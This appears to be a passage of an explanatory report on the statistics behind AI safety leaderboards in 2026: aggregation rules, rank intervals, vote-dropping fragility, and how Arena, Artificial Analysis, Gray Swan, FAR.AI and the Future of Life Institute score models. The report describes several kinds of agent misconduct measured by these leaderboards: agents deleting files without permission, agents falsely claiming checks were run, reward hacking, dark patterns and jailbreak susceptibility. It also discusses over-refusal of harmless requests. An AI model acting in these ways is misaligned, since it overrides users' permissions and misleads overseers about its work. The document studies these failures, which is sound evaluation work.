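The order under mean win rate still depends on which models are compared. With only GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, Gemini ranks above Claude, 60% to 57%. Adding DeepSeek R1 puts Claude ahead, 67.5% to 60%, because R1 loses to Claude on all five tests but beats Gemini by one point on two of them. Those two one-point differences decide second place, though they could easily be due to chance or rounding.

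### Whether one safety score makes sense

A single score is easier to justify if models that do well on one safety test also tend to do well on the others. Two studies from 2026 reach different conclusions on whether models do.

Petrova and Burden tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, such as flattery, deception and resistance to shutdown, often over several turns of conversation. They used principal component analysis, which finds the combination of scores that explains the most variation between models. This main component, which they call a general alignment factor, explained 60.2% of the variation, and the next explained 7.8%. Scores for every behaviour except self-preservation rose with the main component. Self-preservation had a loading of −0.113, which, with only 24 models, is hard to distinguish from no relationship.

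The pattern may not be stable, because the study had fewer models than behaviours. A single AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, judged every scenario, so any general bias for or against a model's manner could make that model's scores rise or fall together. The factor also correlated at 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index among the 19 models that had both scores, so a ranking based on the factor would partly reward general ability.

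Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found at least two separate qualities, and probably three. They collected responses from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and used the 134 models with complete results to study how the benchmarks relate. For each benchmark, they estimated every model's ability θ with the formula

P(safe response) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. The Rasch model is the special case in which a is the same for every item. They then looked for common factors behind the eight sets of abilities. One factor explained 47% of the variation, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They named the three factors:

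- **Refusal strictness** is how readily a model refuses. Models that did well on HarmBench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether they answer harmless requests that look harmful.
- **Truthfulness** was almost unrelated to strictness, with a correlation of 0.01.
- **Contextual harm** was related to strictness, with a correlation of 0.65, but didn't show the same conflict with answering harmless requests.

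The number of factors is uncertain, because some statistical criteria favoured two instead of three. All of them rejected a single factor.

The choice of tests may explain much of the disagreement between the studies. None of Prolific's six categories specifically covers needless refusals, which produced the strongest conflict in the item-response study. Among the five benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues group as measures of harm, the average correlation was 0.57, close to the 0.54 among Prolific's behaviours. A single score may therefore summarise resistance to harmful behaviour reasonably well, but it works poorly when it also covers helpfulness or truthfulness.

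A third analysis, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, compared six models on four benchmarks and found that their ranking reversed from one benchmark to another. It estimated the reliability of a combined score at zero, on a scale where 1 is perfect. However, the 95% interval ran up to 0.752, so a combined score could still be fairly reliable.

A high correlation between tests isn't enough to decide which combined score to publish. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged HarmBench, SORRY-Bench (another test of harmful requests) and OR-Bench-Hard, which penalizes needless refusals. Models' estimated abilities on the three tests had an average correlation of −0.18, because models that did better on the first two tended to do worse on OR-Bench-Hard. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores raised the correlation to 0.78, and 25 well-chosen items could then reproduce the full ranking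 almost exactly. But the reversed score rewards needless refusals, so it measures strictness, and a model that refused everything would come first. R would rank above S on the reversed score whatever weights were used.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting each ability separately and justifying the weights in any combined score. For R and S, a ranker could publish both results for each model, along with the 78% weight at which the order changes. Readers could then decide for themselves how many needless refusals are worth accepting to prevent one dangerous reply.

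## Testing whether the top place survives and reporting the result

Before publishing a ranking, its makers can use data they already have to test the top place in three ways. They can estimate how far chance could have moved each model, look for a handful of votes that decide the winner, and rerun the ranking under other reasonable rules.

### Intervals for the gap between two models

In the running example, the votes form a chain, so the standard error of the gap between two neighbouring models is √(1/wins + 1/losses). C leads B by 0.69 with a standard error of √(1/2 + 1/1), or 1.22. The 95% interval runs from −1.71 to 3.09, so C could be much safer than B or much less safe. B leads A by 0.41 with a standard error of 0.20, and its 95% interval of 0.005 to 0.81 barely excludes zero.

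That formula assumes that all votes are independent, but one person's votes reflect the same tastes. Suppose 20 people each cast five of the 100 votes on B and A, and two votes by the same person have a correlation of 0.2. The standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 4 × 0.2), to 0.27, and the interval becomes −0.13 to 0.94. B's lead is so narrow that even a correlation of 0.01 would put zero inside the interval.

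Clustered resampling allows for this by redrawing whole raters and prompts instead of single votes:

1. Draw raters at random, with replacement, until there are as many draws as raters. Some raters will appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw prompts in the same way.
3. Weight each vote by the number of times its rater came up multiplied by the number of times its prompt did.
4. Refit the ranking and record the gap between every pair of models.
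5. Repeat this at least 1,000 times. The standard deviation of a gap across the refits is its standard error.

This works badly for a model like C. Even if every resample kept three votes on C, a third of the resamples would contain only wins or only losses for C, and those resamples give C no finite strength without a prior.

*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) measured how much clustering matters for safety ratings. The researchers used the DICES ratings to simulate two models, one that matched the human raters and one with 30% of its ratings changed at random. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.019 when they drew new raters for each conversation, but 0.045 when they kept the same raters across conversations. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if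 the models were equally good. In a set of social media comments that raters had judged in batches of 20, keeping the batches together raised the number of ratings needed for a significant result from 500 to 2,500.

Accounting for clustering doesn't always change the conclusion. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) ranks models by the research ideas they propose, using 1,200 comparisons in 200 groups. The comparisons within each group share the same background papers. Resampling whole groups made the Bradley-Terry intervals 11% to 27% wider, but the order stayed the same in all 10,000 resamples.

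Outsiders often can't run this check. Arena's public vote data omit voters' identities, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* notes, so outsiders can't tell whether one person cast many of the votes. Zilinskas and colleagues resampled individual votes in the French arena and acknowledge that their intervals can't account for repeat users.

### Choosing what to resample

The right unit depends on what the ranking is supposed to predict. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) compared 15 models on 57 subjects of the knowledge test MMLU, with 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the instructions. Treating all 570,000 answers per model as independent gave every model a single clear rank. Treating each subject as one unit made the intervals overlap, and three models could have held fourth place. Treating each wording as one unit gave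 clear ranks again.

The scores were identical in all three analyses. Treating answers as independent supports a claim only about those questions, while treating subjects as units supports a claim about new subjects. The same limit applies to a safety ranking tested on seven kinds of harm. If readers will use the ranking to predict how models behave on an eighth kind, whoever ranks the models should resample the kinds of harm, though seven is a small sample.

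### Turning gaps into rank intervals

A rank interval is the range of places a model could hold, given the uncertainty in the data. The model's best place is one plus the number of models that are clearly better, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number that are clearly worse.

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes a version of this counting rule in which a model is clearly better if its whole score interval lies above the other's. Testing each gap directly is more sensitive. With D fixed at 0, the intervals for B (1.99 to 3.21) and A (1.74 to 2.66) overlap, but the interval for the gap between them excludes zero.

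Testing many gaps also raises the chance of at least one false alarm. Holm's method corrects for this by testing the pairs in order, from the clearest gap to the least clear, with the strictest limits first. With six pairs, the first p-value must be below 5%/6, the second below 5%/5 and so on, and testing stops at the first failure. In the running example, the gaps between D and each of the other three models pass. B's lead over A is tested fourth and fails, because its p-value of 0.047 is above the limit of 5%/3, or about 0.017.

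| Model | Rank interval without correction | Rank interval with Holm's correction |
|---|---|---|
| B | 1–2 | 1–3 |
| C | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| A | 2–3 | 1–3 |
| D | 4 | 4 |

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) certifies that a model belongs to the top k if the worst place in its corrected interval is k or better. A, B and C all qualify for the top three, but none qualifies for first place.

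When models are tied, ranking them in every resample and reporting the middle 95% of each model's ranks gives unreliable intervals. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) found in simulations that, when there were ties, such intervals contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for intervals built from pairwise tests. Two equally good models almost always have slightly different scores in the original data, and ordinary resampling treats that chance difference as real.

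Xu and colleagues reduce the problem by drawing smaller resamples, in which random variation is larger than small accidental gaps between models' scores. They drew 268 tasks at a time from the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. The two tied leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of resamples, and the third-placed model in 26.4%. Both leaders' 80% rank intervals ran from first to sixth.

Xu and colleagues also group models into tiers. Working down from the top, they add a model to the current tier if its rank interval and those of all the models already in the tier share at least one place. On SWE-bench Verified, 13 of the 173 models were in the top tier. That tier grew to 24 models with 95% intervals and 29 with 99% intervals, so anyone who publishes tiers needs to state the interval level. Twelve of the 14 benchmarks they examined had more than one model in the top tier.

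Ordinary rank intervals are meant for a single calculation, as *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) points out, but people check a live leaderboard repeatedly. Someone who announces a new leader the first time the intervals separate will be wrong more than 5% of the time. With enough data, even a difference of a tenth of a point becomes statistically clear, whether or not it matters, so Neuhof and Benjamini suggest setting a margin in advance, such as two percentage points, and counting one model as better only if it leads by more than that.

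### Dropping a handful of votes

Intervals show how much a ranking would vary with another random set of votes. A separate check looks for the smallest group of existing votes that decides the winner. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, developed a fast way to find one:

1. Fit the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes.
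2. Take the leader and its closest rival. For each vote, estimate how much the gap between them would change without it.
3. Remove the votes that do the most to keep the leader ahead, up to a limit such as 1% of the data.
4. Refit the model to the remaining votes. If the order hasn't changed, try the next closest rival.

Step 2 uses a formula from calculus instead of a separate refit for every vote, so a laptop can check about 50,000 votes in under three minutes. The refit in step 4 confirms that any reversal is real. However, the method can miss groups of votes that matter only in combination, so finding no reversal doesn't prove that the leader's top place is secure.

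Huang and colleagues applied the method to several AI arenas and, for comparison, to sports results:

| Data | Judged by | Results removed to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | Final scores | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Search Arena | Users | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
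| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

On Chatbot Arena, the leader and runner-up were two preview versions of GPT-4. In each of the two decisive votes, the runner-up had lost to a much weaker model, and removing both votes moved it into first place. Such upsets have an outsized effect because the fit assigns them a very low probability.

Removing just two votes could unseat the leader, mainly because the top two versions were almost tied. When Huang and colleagues first removed every contest involving the second-placed model, they had to remove 38 more votes to change the leader. With the second to fifth models all gone, they had to remove 63. That is still only about 0.1% of the data, so the leader had several close rivals. Removing votes at random was much less likely to unseat the leader, which stayed first in 77 of 100 trials that dropped 1% of the votes and in 97% of trials that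 dropped 0.1%.

A near-tie at the top can make a ranking fragile even when the votes are good, so the result is little evidence about their quality. Careless annotators can't affect the outcome of a basketball game, yet dropping 17 of nearly 110,000 games changes which team ranks first. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because experts judged 80 carefully designed questions. That may be part of the reason, but MT-bench also has only six models, so a close rival for first place is less likely. Using an AI judge instead of human judges made the ranking more robust on Chatbot Arena but less robust on MT-bench.

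When the researchers showed the two decisive pairs of replies to GPT-5.1, it picked the GPT-4 reply both times. The two voters may well have made mistakes. But the method searches for surprising votes, so finding two odd ones is not evidence about the other 57,475 votes. Deleting the two would also be a poor remedy, because someone compiling a ranking could use the same search to choose which votes to delete to promote a favourite model.

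Confidence intervals show only some of this fragility. LMArena bases its ranks on these intervals, so models whose intervals overlap can share a place. Even so, removing 29 votes changed which models ranked first on Chatbot Arena. In an arena for web development, one model held first place alone until the researchers removed 160 of the 10,501 votes.

In the running example, removing one vote changes the leader. With a prior standard deviation of 1, B leads C by 0.73 to 0.60, but without C's only defeat, C would have two wins out of two and move into first place. B's lead over A is sturdier, since reversing it would require removing 18 of B's 60 wins. A ranker who knows who cast each vote can also drop one rater at a time to see whether the leader's place depends on one person.

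### Rerunning the ranking under other rules

The third check is to apply every defensible aggregation rule to the same data. The ranker should list the rules before seeing any results, because otherwise it is easy to keep the ones that favour an expected winner. The list should leave out rules that clearly don't suit the data. In the running example, these are the win rate, because A met the weak model D 200 times, and Elo, because the order of votes on released models carries no information.

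The remaining rules are the Bradley-Terry fits and the cautious lower bound. The main rule is the Bradley-Terry fit with a prior standard deviation of 1, and Kendall's tau measures how closely each of the other rankings agrees with the ranking from that fit.

| Rule | Order | Rank correlation with the main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Prior standard deviation of 1 (main rule) | B, C, A, D | 1 |
| Prior standard deviation of 0.5 | B, A, C, D | 0.67 |
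| Prior standard deviation of 2 | C, B, A, D | 0.67 |
| No prior | C, B, A, D | 0.67 |
| Lower 95% bound, no prior | B, A, C, D | 0.67 |

B comes first under three rules and C under two, so first place depends on the choice of rule. These counts aren't probabilities, because adding another wide prior to the list would produce a tie.

The table also shows why a rank correlation isn't enough. All four alternatives have a Kendall's tau of 0.67, but only two of them change the leader. Tau counts every pair of models equally, so swapping the top two models lowers it no more than swapping two neighbors in the middle. With 20 models there are 190 pairs, so swapping the top two still leaves a tau of 0.99, and moving the fifth model to first place leaves 0.96.

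*FinTrace* (2026), a test of how AI agents handle financial tasks, averages nine measures. Dropping any one of them gave results that correlated with the original at 0.974 or more and kept the same three models at the top. Three other ways of combining the measures changed the order of only one pair, in the middle of the list. In *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), which tests how models adapt their tone to a prompt, the leader depended on the formula. All the combined scores correlated with the published ranking at 0.79 or more and had the same top four. But DeepSeek-V3.2 came first under the published formula, while Gemma-3-27B came first on one of that formula's main components alone.

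The largest recent comparison of ranking methods found that most agree when there is plenty of data. Hariri and colleagues applied 72 methods to their mathematics results, with 80 runs per problem. On each of the four tests, the average correlation with the ranking by accuracy was between 0.93 and 0.95, and 19 to 34 methods gave exactly the same order. The lowest correlations, between 0.68 and 0.79, came mostly from a few voting rules and from methods that weight problems by difficulty.

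With one run per problem, even the best methods reached correlations of only 0.78 to 0.86 on the separate tests. A correlation of 0.79 means that about 20 of the 190 pairs of models are in the wrong order. On the hardest test, 21 methods tied for best, so more runs would have helped but a more sophisticated method would not. Repeating the analysis on random groups of 5, 10 or 15 models gave similar results.

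As with the Rasch lower bound, a steady method isn't necessarily accurate. With all four tests pooled, the steadiest method was Nanson's rule, which repeatedly eliminates the models with below-average scores. Its single-run rankings correlated at 0.89 with its own full ranking but at only 0.81 with the ranking by accuracy. Comparing different rules is therefore still necessary even when repeated runs of one rule agree.

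These findings come from tests in which every model attempted every problem, so they offer little reassurance about arena votes, where some models have faced only weak opponents. Elo did badly even on complete data. In simulations with Hariri and colleagues' *Scorio.jl* software, most methods using one trial per task ranked the same model first as the reference ranking, which used 64. Elo did so in 40% of the simulated datasets with one trial per task, and in only 20% with 32.

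### Why the winner's score is too high

As the shrinkage examples showed, part of the top-scoring model's lead is usually luck. Picking the highest score after seeing the results biases the winner's score upward, even though each model's score was unbiased beforehand. With failure rates, the lowest wins, so the winner's rate looks too low. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't correct this, because it is centred on the biased score.

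Using the same requests for every model usually reduces the bias, because an easy set of requests then raises all the scores together instead of helping one model win. The bias is largest with small samples, noisy data and near-ties, according to *Valuing Winners* (2026). When one model is far ahead, a correction is usually unnecessary and can add more error than it removes.

On SWE-bench Verified, Xu and colleagues' correction reduces the leaders' advantage over the third-placed model from 0.4 points to 0.1. The largest correction in their study was for a test with only 50 tasks. Halving the bias takes about four times as many tasks.

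A simpler remedy is to choose the winner with one set of prompts and score it again with another. The second score has no selection bias as long as the ranker publishes it regardless of the result. This is especially useful for safety, where a customer may care more about the winner's actual failure rate than its rank.

### What to publish

Readers need six things to judge a ranking:

- The exact question that raters answered, or the definition of a failure.
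- The number of comparisons for every pair of models, including pairs with none.
- The aggregation rule and the width of any prior.
- Rank intervals or tiers, with their confidence level and the unit that the ranker resampled.
- The rules on the advance list that give a different leader.
- The raw judgements, with an anonymous code for each rater and prompt.

The raw data should include ties, "both bad" votes and which side each reply appeared on. If some replies contain dangerous instructions, the publisher can withhold their text and still release the verdicts. Rater codes matter most, because nobody else can repeat the clustered resampling without them.

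For the running example, a finished report could look like this:

| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | D is the least safe of the four. The votes do not settle which of A, B and C is safest. |
| Question | Which of these two replies is safer? |
| Comparisons | A and D: 200. A and B: 100. B and C: 3. A and C, B and D, C and D: none. |
| Main rule | Bradley-Terry with a normal prior, standard deviation of 1 (174 Elo points) |
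| Scores | B 0.73, C 0.60, A 0.38, D −1.72 |
| Rank intervals | A, B and C: 1–3. D: 4. (95% for all models together, from the fit without a prior, treating votes as independent.) |
| First place by rule | B under three of the five listed rules, C under two |
| Rules excluded in advance | Win rate (uneven opponents), which would put A first, and Elo (depends on the order of votes) |
| Fewest votes that change the leader | 1 of 303 |
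| Raw judgements | One row per vote, with rater code, prompt code, models, sides, verdict and date |

The report also shows where more votes are needed, since C has been compared with B only three times and has never been compared with A. If C kept winning two out of three votes against B, its lead over B would pass an uncorrected 95% test after 36 votes.

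## How far the safety rankings published in 2026 depend on their method

Six safety rankings current in December 2026 cover chatbots, agents and the companies that build them. Two come from Arena. Its Alignment Index, launched on 8 October, scores agents on how they behaved while working for real users. Its agent safety ranking, published on 3 December and described by 凤凰网, shows how often agents carry out dangerous requests. Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index on 1 December. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI testing firm Gray Swan, gives results for each kind of hazard. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, ranks models by how hard their safeguards are to break. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) ranks companies using reviewers' grades.

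| Ranking | Evidence | Coverage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, Alignment Index | 90,000 sessions with real users | 27 models | Several failure signals combined |
| Arena, agent safety | 735 dangerous requests, five runs each, graded by AI | 15 open-weight models | Share of runs in which the agent complies |
| Artificial Analysis | Harmful and harmless requests from five evaluations | 56 models | Mean that gives refusals extra weight |
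| Gray Swan | 17 benchmarks | 78 model reports | A separate rate for each hazard |
| FAR.AI | Automated attacks | 4 models | Estimated cost of breaking the safeguards |
| Future of Life Institute | Evidence about company practices | Companies | Reviewers' grades |

Two safety rankings published in 2026 can disagree because the testers measured different things or because they combined their results differently. Isolating the effect of how results are combined requires keeping the judgements fixed and changing only the aggregation rule. The published figures allow this for parts of the rankings.

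### How Arena combines signals from real sessions

Arena's agent leaderboards don't use pairwise votes. Arena assigns a model to each session at random, records how the session went and estimates how much the model affected the outcome. In the method that Arena published in June 2026, a model's score on one signal is

average outcome in its own sessions − average outcome across all models, each counted equally.

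Random assignment keeps any model from getting easier users than the others. The formula also avoids a weakness of the mean win rate, which is that adding a model can change the order of the existing ones. Suppose three models complete 60%, 50% and 40% of their tasks, so they score +10, 0 and −10. If a fourth model completes 70%, the average rises to 55% and the first three drop to +5, −5 and −15. Adding a model shifts all the existing scores by the same amount, so their order can't change.

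For the original leaderboard, Arena scored five signals separately and averaged the scores. The signals were whether users marked the task a success, whether they praised the agent more than they complained, whether it fixed mistakes when corrected, how quickly it recovered from failed commands, and whether it tried to use tools that don't exist. If models differ much more on one signal than on the others, that signal will largely determine the ranking, as HarmBench did in HELM Safety.

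The Alignment Index covers failures that matter more for safety, including unauthorised actions, false attribution and presenting unfinished work as complete. Arena lists GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest-scoring models. It also reports that leading models still delete files without permission and claim to have run checks they never ran.

Some of these failures do more damage than others, so the weights could change the ranking. Suppose one agent takes unauthorised actions in 1% of sessions and makes false claims in 5%, while another has rates of 3% and 2%. With equal weights, the second agent looks safer, averaging 2.5% against 3.0%. If an unauthorised action counts twice as much as a false claim, the first looks safer, averaging 2.3% against 2.7%. A company that lets agents edit its files might well give unauthorised actions this extra weight.

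Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) shows a change of this kind in real data, although it measures performance and not safety. On 22 November, it covered 69 models and more than a million sessions, and Claude Fable 5.2 led the combined index by 107 points. On task completion alone, however, Claude Sonnet 5.5 came first with 1,346 points to Fable's 1,338. Fable's lead in the combined index must therefore come mostly from the other signals, which are praise, steerability and reliable use of the command line.

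Twelve models appear in the top 15 of both lists. Among these, 10 of the 66 pairs change order, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.70. The same three models hold the top three places on both lists, though the choice of signal affects which of them comes first.

### When Arena redefined its signals

Changing a signal's definition can change the rankings even if the weights stay the same. Arena's steerability signal originally measured how often an agent fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. An agent got no credit for rarely making mistakes. On 30 September 2026, Arena began scoring every turn it could judge, so that getting something right the first time counts. The new score also penalises repeated corrections more than a single correction that the agent acts on at once.

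A simplified example shows how this can reverse an order. Suppose two agents each take 100 turns.

| Agent | Mistakes | Mistakes fixed after correction | Share of mistakes fixed | Share of turns right first time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 1 | 50% | 98% |
| Y | 20 | 16 | 80% | 80% |

Y ranks first on the old kind of score, while X ranks first on the new kind. It is reasonable to measure how well an agent responds to correction, as the old score does, but that score is a poor indicator of how often a user will have to correct the agent.

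On 12 October, Arena made a similar change to its signal for command-line errors. The old score counted how many turns an agent took to recover from an error, so it used only sessions with errors. The new score counts failures per command. Arena also began using an AI judge to detect failures instead of fixed rules, which had flagged some correct tests and empty searches as errors and missed some real errors.

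Arena then said that many models had shifted. This is direct evidence that scoring definitions change ranks, though Arena's log doesn't include how many models shifted or by how much. Since Arena changed the detection and the scoring together, the shifts can't be attributed to either change alone.

These two signals are part of Arena's performance leaderboard, but safety scores also depend on the same choice of denominator. An agent that issues 200 commands in a session has more chances to do something unauthorised than one that issues 50. If both take one unauthorised action per session, their failure rates per session are equal, but the first agent's rate per command is a quarter of the second's. The rate per session seems more useful to someone handing over a whole job, as long as the jobs are similar.

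### Repeated runs and the definition of compliance

Arena based its agent safety ranking on 735 dangerous requests drawn from 180,000 real conversations. The requests involve cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. Arena ran each request five times on each of the 15 models, in a sandbox without internet access, and used AI models to grade the results.

凤凰网 reports that Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, had the lowest rate, at 3.6%. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was second lowest at 8.4%, and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash was highest at 44.2%. Chance is unlikely to explain Inkling's lead over Kimi. Even if five runs of the same request provided no more information than one, the 95% margin of error on the 4.8-point gap would be about 2.4 points.

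If a request counts as failed when any of its five runs fails, the average failure rate rises from 15% to 28.8%, and MiniMax's rises to 68.3%. MiniMax's rate would have reached about 95% if its runs had been independent, so it must refuse some requests fairly consistently and comply with others.

The single-run rates limit what the five-run rates of the top two models can be. A model's five-run rate equals its single-run rate if it always fails on the same requests, and is five times as high if it never fails on the same request twice. Inkling's five-run rate is therefore between 3.6% and 18%, and Kimi's is between 8.4% and 42%. These ranges overlap, so Kimi could come first. But if Kimi's rate rose in line with the average, to about 16%, Inkling's would have to rise to about four and a half times its single-run rate to match it. This would happen only if Inkling's failures were scattered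 almost at random across requests, so Inkling probably leads under both rules.

A stricter definition of compliance could matter more. In 29.5% of cases, the model refused but had already taken some action. Counting these cases as failures would raise the average failure rate from 15% to at least 40%, assuming that every run without compliance ended in a refusal. Some of those actions may have been harmless, such as opening a file to check its contents, but an agent that sends a fraudulent message before refusing has still caused harm. A model that often acts before refusing would fall furthest under the stricter definition.

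Agents complied in 26.9% of runs that began with a tool call, compared with 2.1% of runs that began with text. Tests that cover only an agent's written reply could miss much of this behaviour.

The mix of requests affects the scores too. Agents complied with 18.9% of fraud requests but only 11.6% of cyberattack requests. Adding more fraud requests would raise the average, but it would change the ranking only if it raised some models' scores more than others'.

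AI graders may also favour some models. In separate research on preference votes, Arena found that AI judges choose their own responses 70% more often than people choose them. A similar bias could affect this ranking if a grader and a tested model come from the same developer.

Arena calls the ranking a preview. It covers only models with downloadable weights, and no user pressed the agents further after a refusal. Arena plans to test closed models with the same method. Until it does, the ranking doesn't show how Inkling, which came first, compares with Claude, Gemini or GPT models.

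### The weight on refusals

The Artificial Analysis Safety Index combines five evaluations. Four are versions of public tests, and the fifth checks whether common jailbreaking methods get round a model's refusals. The first version of the index covers harms that almost everyone condemns, such as offensive cyberattacks, child abuse and help with chemical or biological weapons. It leaves out subjects such as bias and manipulation, where the right response is more often a matter of judgement.

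Artificial Analysis combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the answer rate on harmless ones, giving more weight to refusals. The arithmetic is the same as for models R and S. If one model refuses r points more of the harmful requests than its rival but answers a points fewer of the harmless ones, it leads in a weighted arithmetic mean when the weight on refusals exceeds

a / (a + r).

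When harmful requests make up more than 50% of the score, their exact weight affects which model ranks higher only if the more cautious model loses more points on harmless requests than it gains on harmful ones.

The HELM Safety scores that the Future of Life Institute published for six models in 2025 give an idea of how often that happens. HarmBench can serve as a measure of refusals, and XSTest as a rough measure of answering harmless requests, though it also contains some unsafe prompts, according to Stanford AIMS's *XSTest*. At every weight above 50%, GPT-5 comes first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 second, DeepSeek R1 fifth and Grok 4 last. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick change places, when the weight passes 67%.

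That order is stable because the models' HarmBench scores are mostly far apart. But the best models may refuse at almost the same rate on harms that nearly all developers try to block. If one model refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 90% of harmless ones, and another refuses 98% and answers 95%, the first ranks higher only if refusing harmful requests counts for more than 83% of the total score. The weight therefore matters most near the top of the list, where buyers are most likely to choose.

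The index also measures something different for open and closed models. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, the separate programs that screen requests and replies. It does this to simulate a motivated attacker, and it is a fair test of misuse because an attacker can download an open model and run it without classifiers. A bank that runs the same model with classifiers faces a different risk, and changing how the index weights its components would not make the published score an estimate of that risk.

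### Separate rates for each hazard

Gray Swan publishes a rate for each hazard, so readers can choose how to combine the rates. Its front page gives three rates for each of three models released in November 2026. Two measure the chance that a single attempt breaks the model's safeguards against helping with chemical or biological weapons. The third measures reward hacking, which is how often an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. The means and worst results below come from the published rates.

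| Model | Chemical | Biological | Reward hacking | Mean | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% | 6.6% | 8.0% |

Astra has the lowest rate on all three tests, Sol the second lowest and Neon the highest. Ranking by the mean, the worst category or the mean win rate therefore gives the same order, as would a weighted average with any positive weights. Chance could still affect the order of Astra and Sol. If attempts were independent, establishing a gap as small as the one between their biological rates would take about 14,000 attempts per model.

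Extending this to all 78 reports would be harder because the models haven't all taken the same tests. GPT-6.2 Astra has 16 results and Neon has eight. The chemical and biological benchmarks cover 54 models each, while the reward-hacking benchmark covers 20. Averaging whatever results are available would make a model look safer if it had skipped tests with high failure rates. For example, Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen used manipulative techniques called dark patterns in 30.7% of cases on one benchmark, far above any rate in the table. A ranker should compare models only on tests they have all taken, or use a statistical model that estimates each test's difficulty, as a Rasch model does for items.

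Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people try to break unnamed models. In the latest, held in November, attempts succeeded least often against GPT-6.1 Terra (0.3%) and most often against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (11.4%). Across the whole competition, only 2.8% of attempts succeeded, but 26% of the 4,508 participants broke at least one model, since each person could try many times. Ranking models by the share of people who broke them could give a different order, because a few experts can break a model many times even if no one else can.

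### Costs of attack and grades for companies

FAR.AI ranks four models by how much it would cost an attacker using FAR.AI's tools to find a broadly reliable jailbreak. This is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cybersecurity. The estimated costs differed by more than a factor of 100. The testers found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

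The three-quarters threshold affects the ranking much as a severity threshold does. A jailbreak that works on 70% of requests is not counted, although it might be very useful to an attacker with one urgent question. A lower threshold would reduce the estimated costs and could change the order of models that are close together. The ranking would also depend on whether the score used the cost of breaking a model in every field or only in its weakest one.

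The two models with the strongest safeguards can't be ranked from these results, which show only that breaking either would probably cost more than the amount the testers simulated. Similarly, a model with no recorded failures may still have a failure rate above zero. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* warns that surviving these attacks doesn't certify a model as secure.

The Future of Life Institute's index grades companies, so it can't show which of a company's models is safest. Models from the same company can differ widely. In Gray Swan's tests, Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of reward-hacking runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, although Google released them within a week of each other.

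When several reviewers grade each company, the method of combining their grades can change the ranking. Suppose three reviewers give one company B, B and F, and another C, C and C. If a B is worth three points, a C two and an F none, the companies tie on the mean, but the first leads on the median grade and the second on the lowest grade. A reader can't tell from an average whether the reviewers agreed that a company was mediocre or disagreed sharply about it, but could if each reviewer's grades were published.

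### Where the rankings agree and disagree

The headline results from Arena, Gray Swan and FAR.AI have no model in common. They can therefore be compared only by developer, and such a comparison can't separate differences between the tests from changes between model versions.

| Developer | HarmBench in HELM Safety, 2025 | FAR.AI, July 2026 | Arena's Alignment Index, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
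| OpenAI | GPT-5: 98% | GPT-5.6 Sol: held | GPT-6.1 Sol: among the highest |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 92% | Claude Fable 5: held | Claude Opus 5.5: among the highest |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 65% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: broke | None named among the highest |
| xAI | Grok 4: 40% | Grok 4.5: broke at the lowest cost | Grok 4.7: among the highest |

The first two columns show the same developers with stronger safeguards, although one score is a share of safe replies and the other an estimated cost. In Gray Swan's figures, both GPT-6.2 models also had lower rates than Gemini 4 Neon on chemical and biological misuse. Three groups of testers using different rules over about a year thus found OpenAI's models harder to misuse than Google's, so the gap probably doesn't depend on the aggregation rule.

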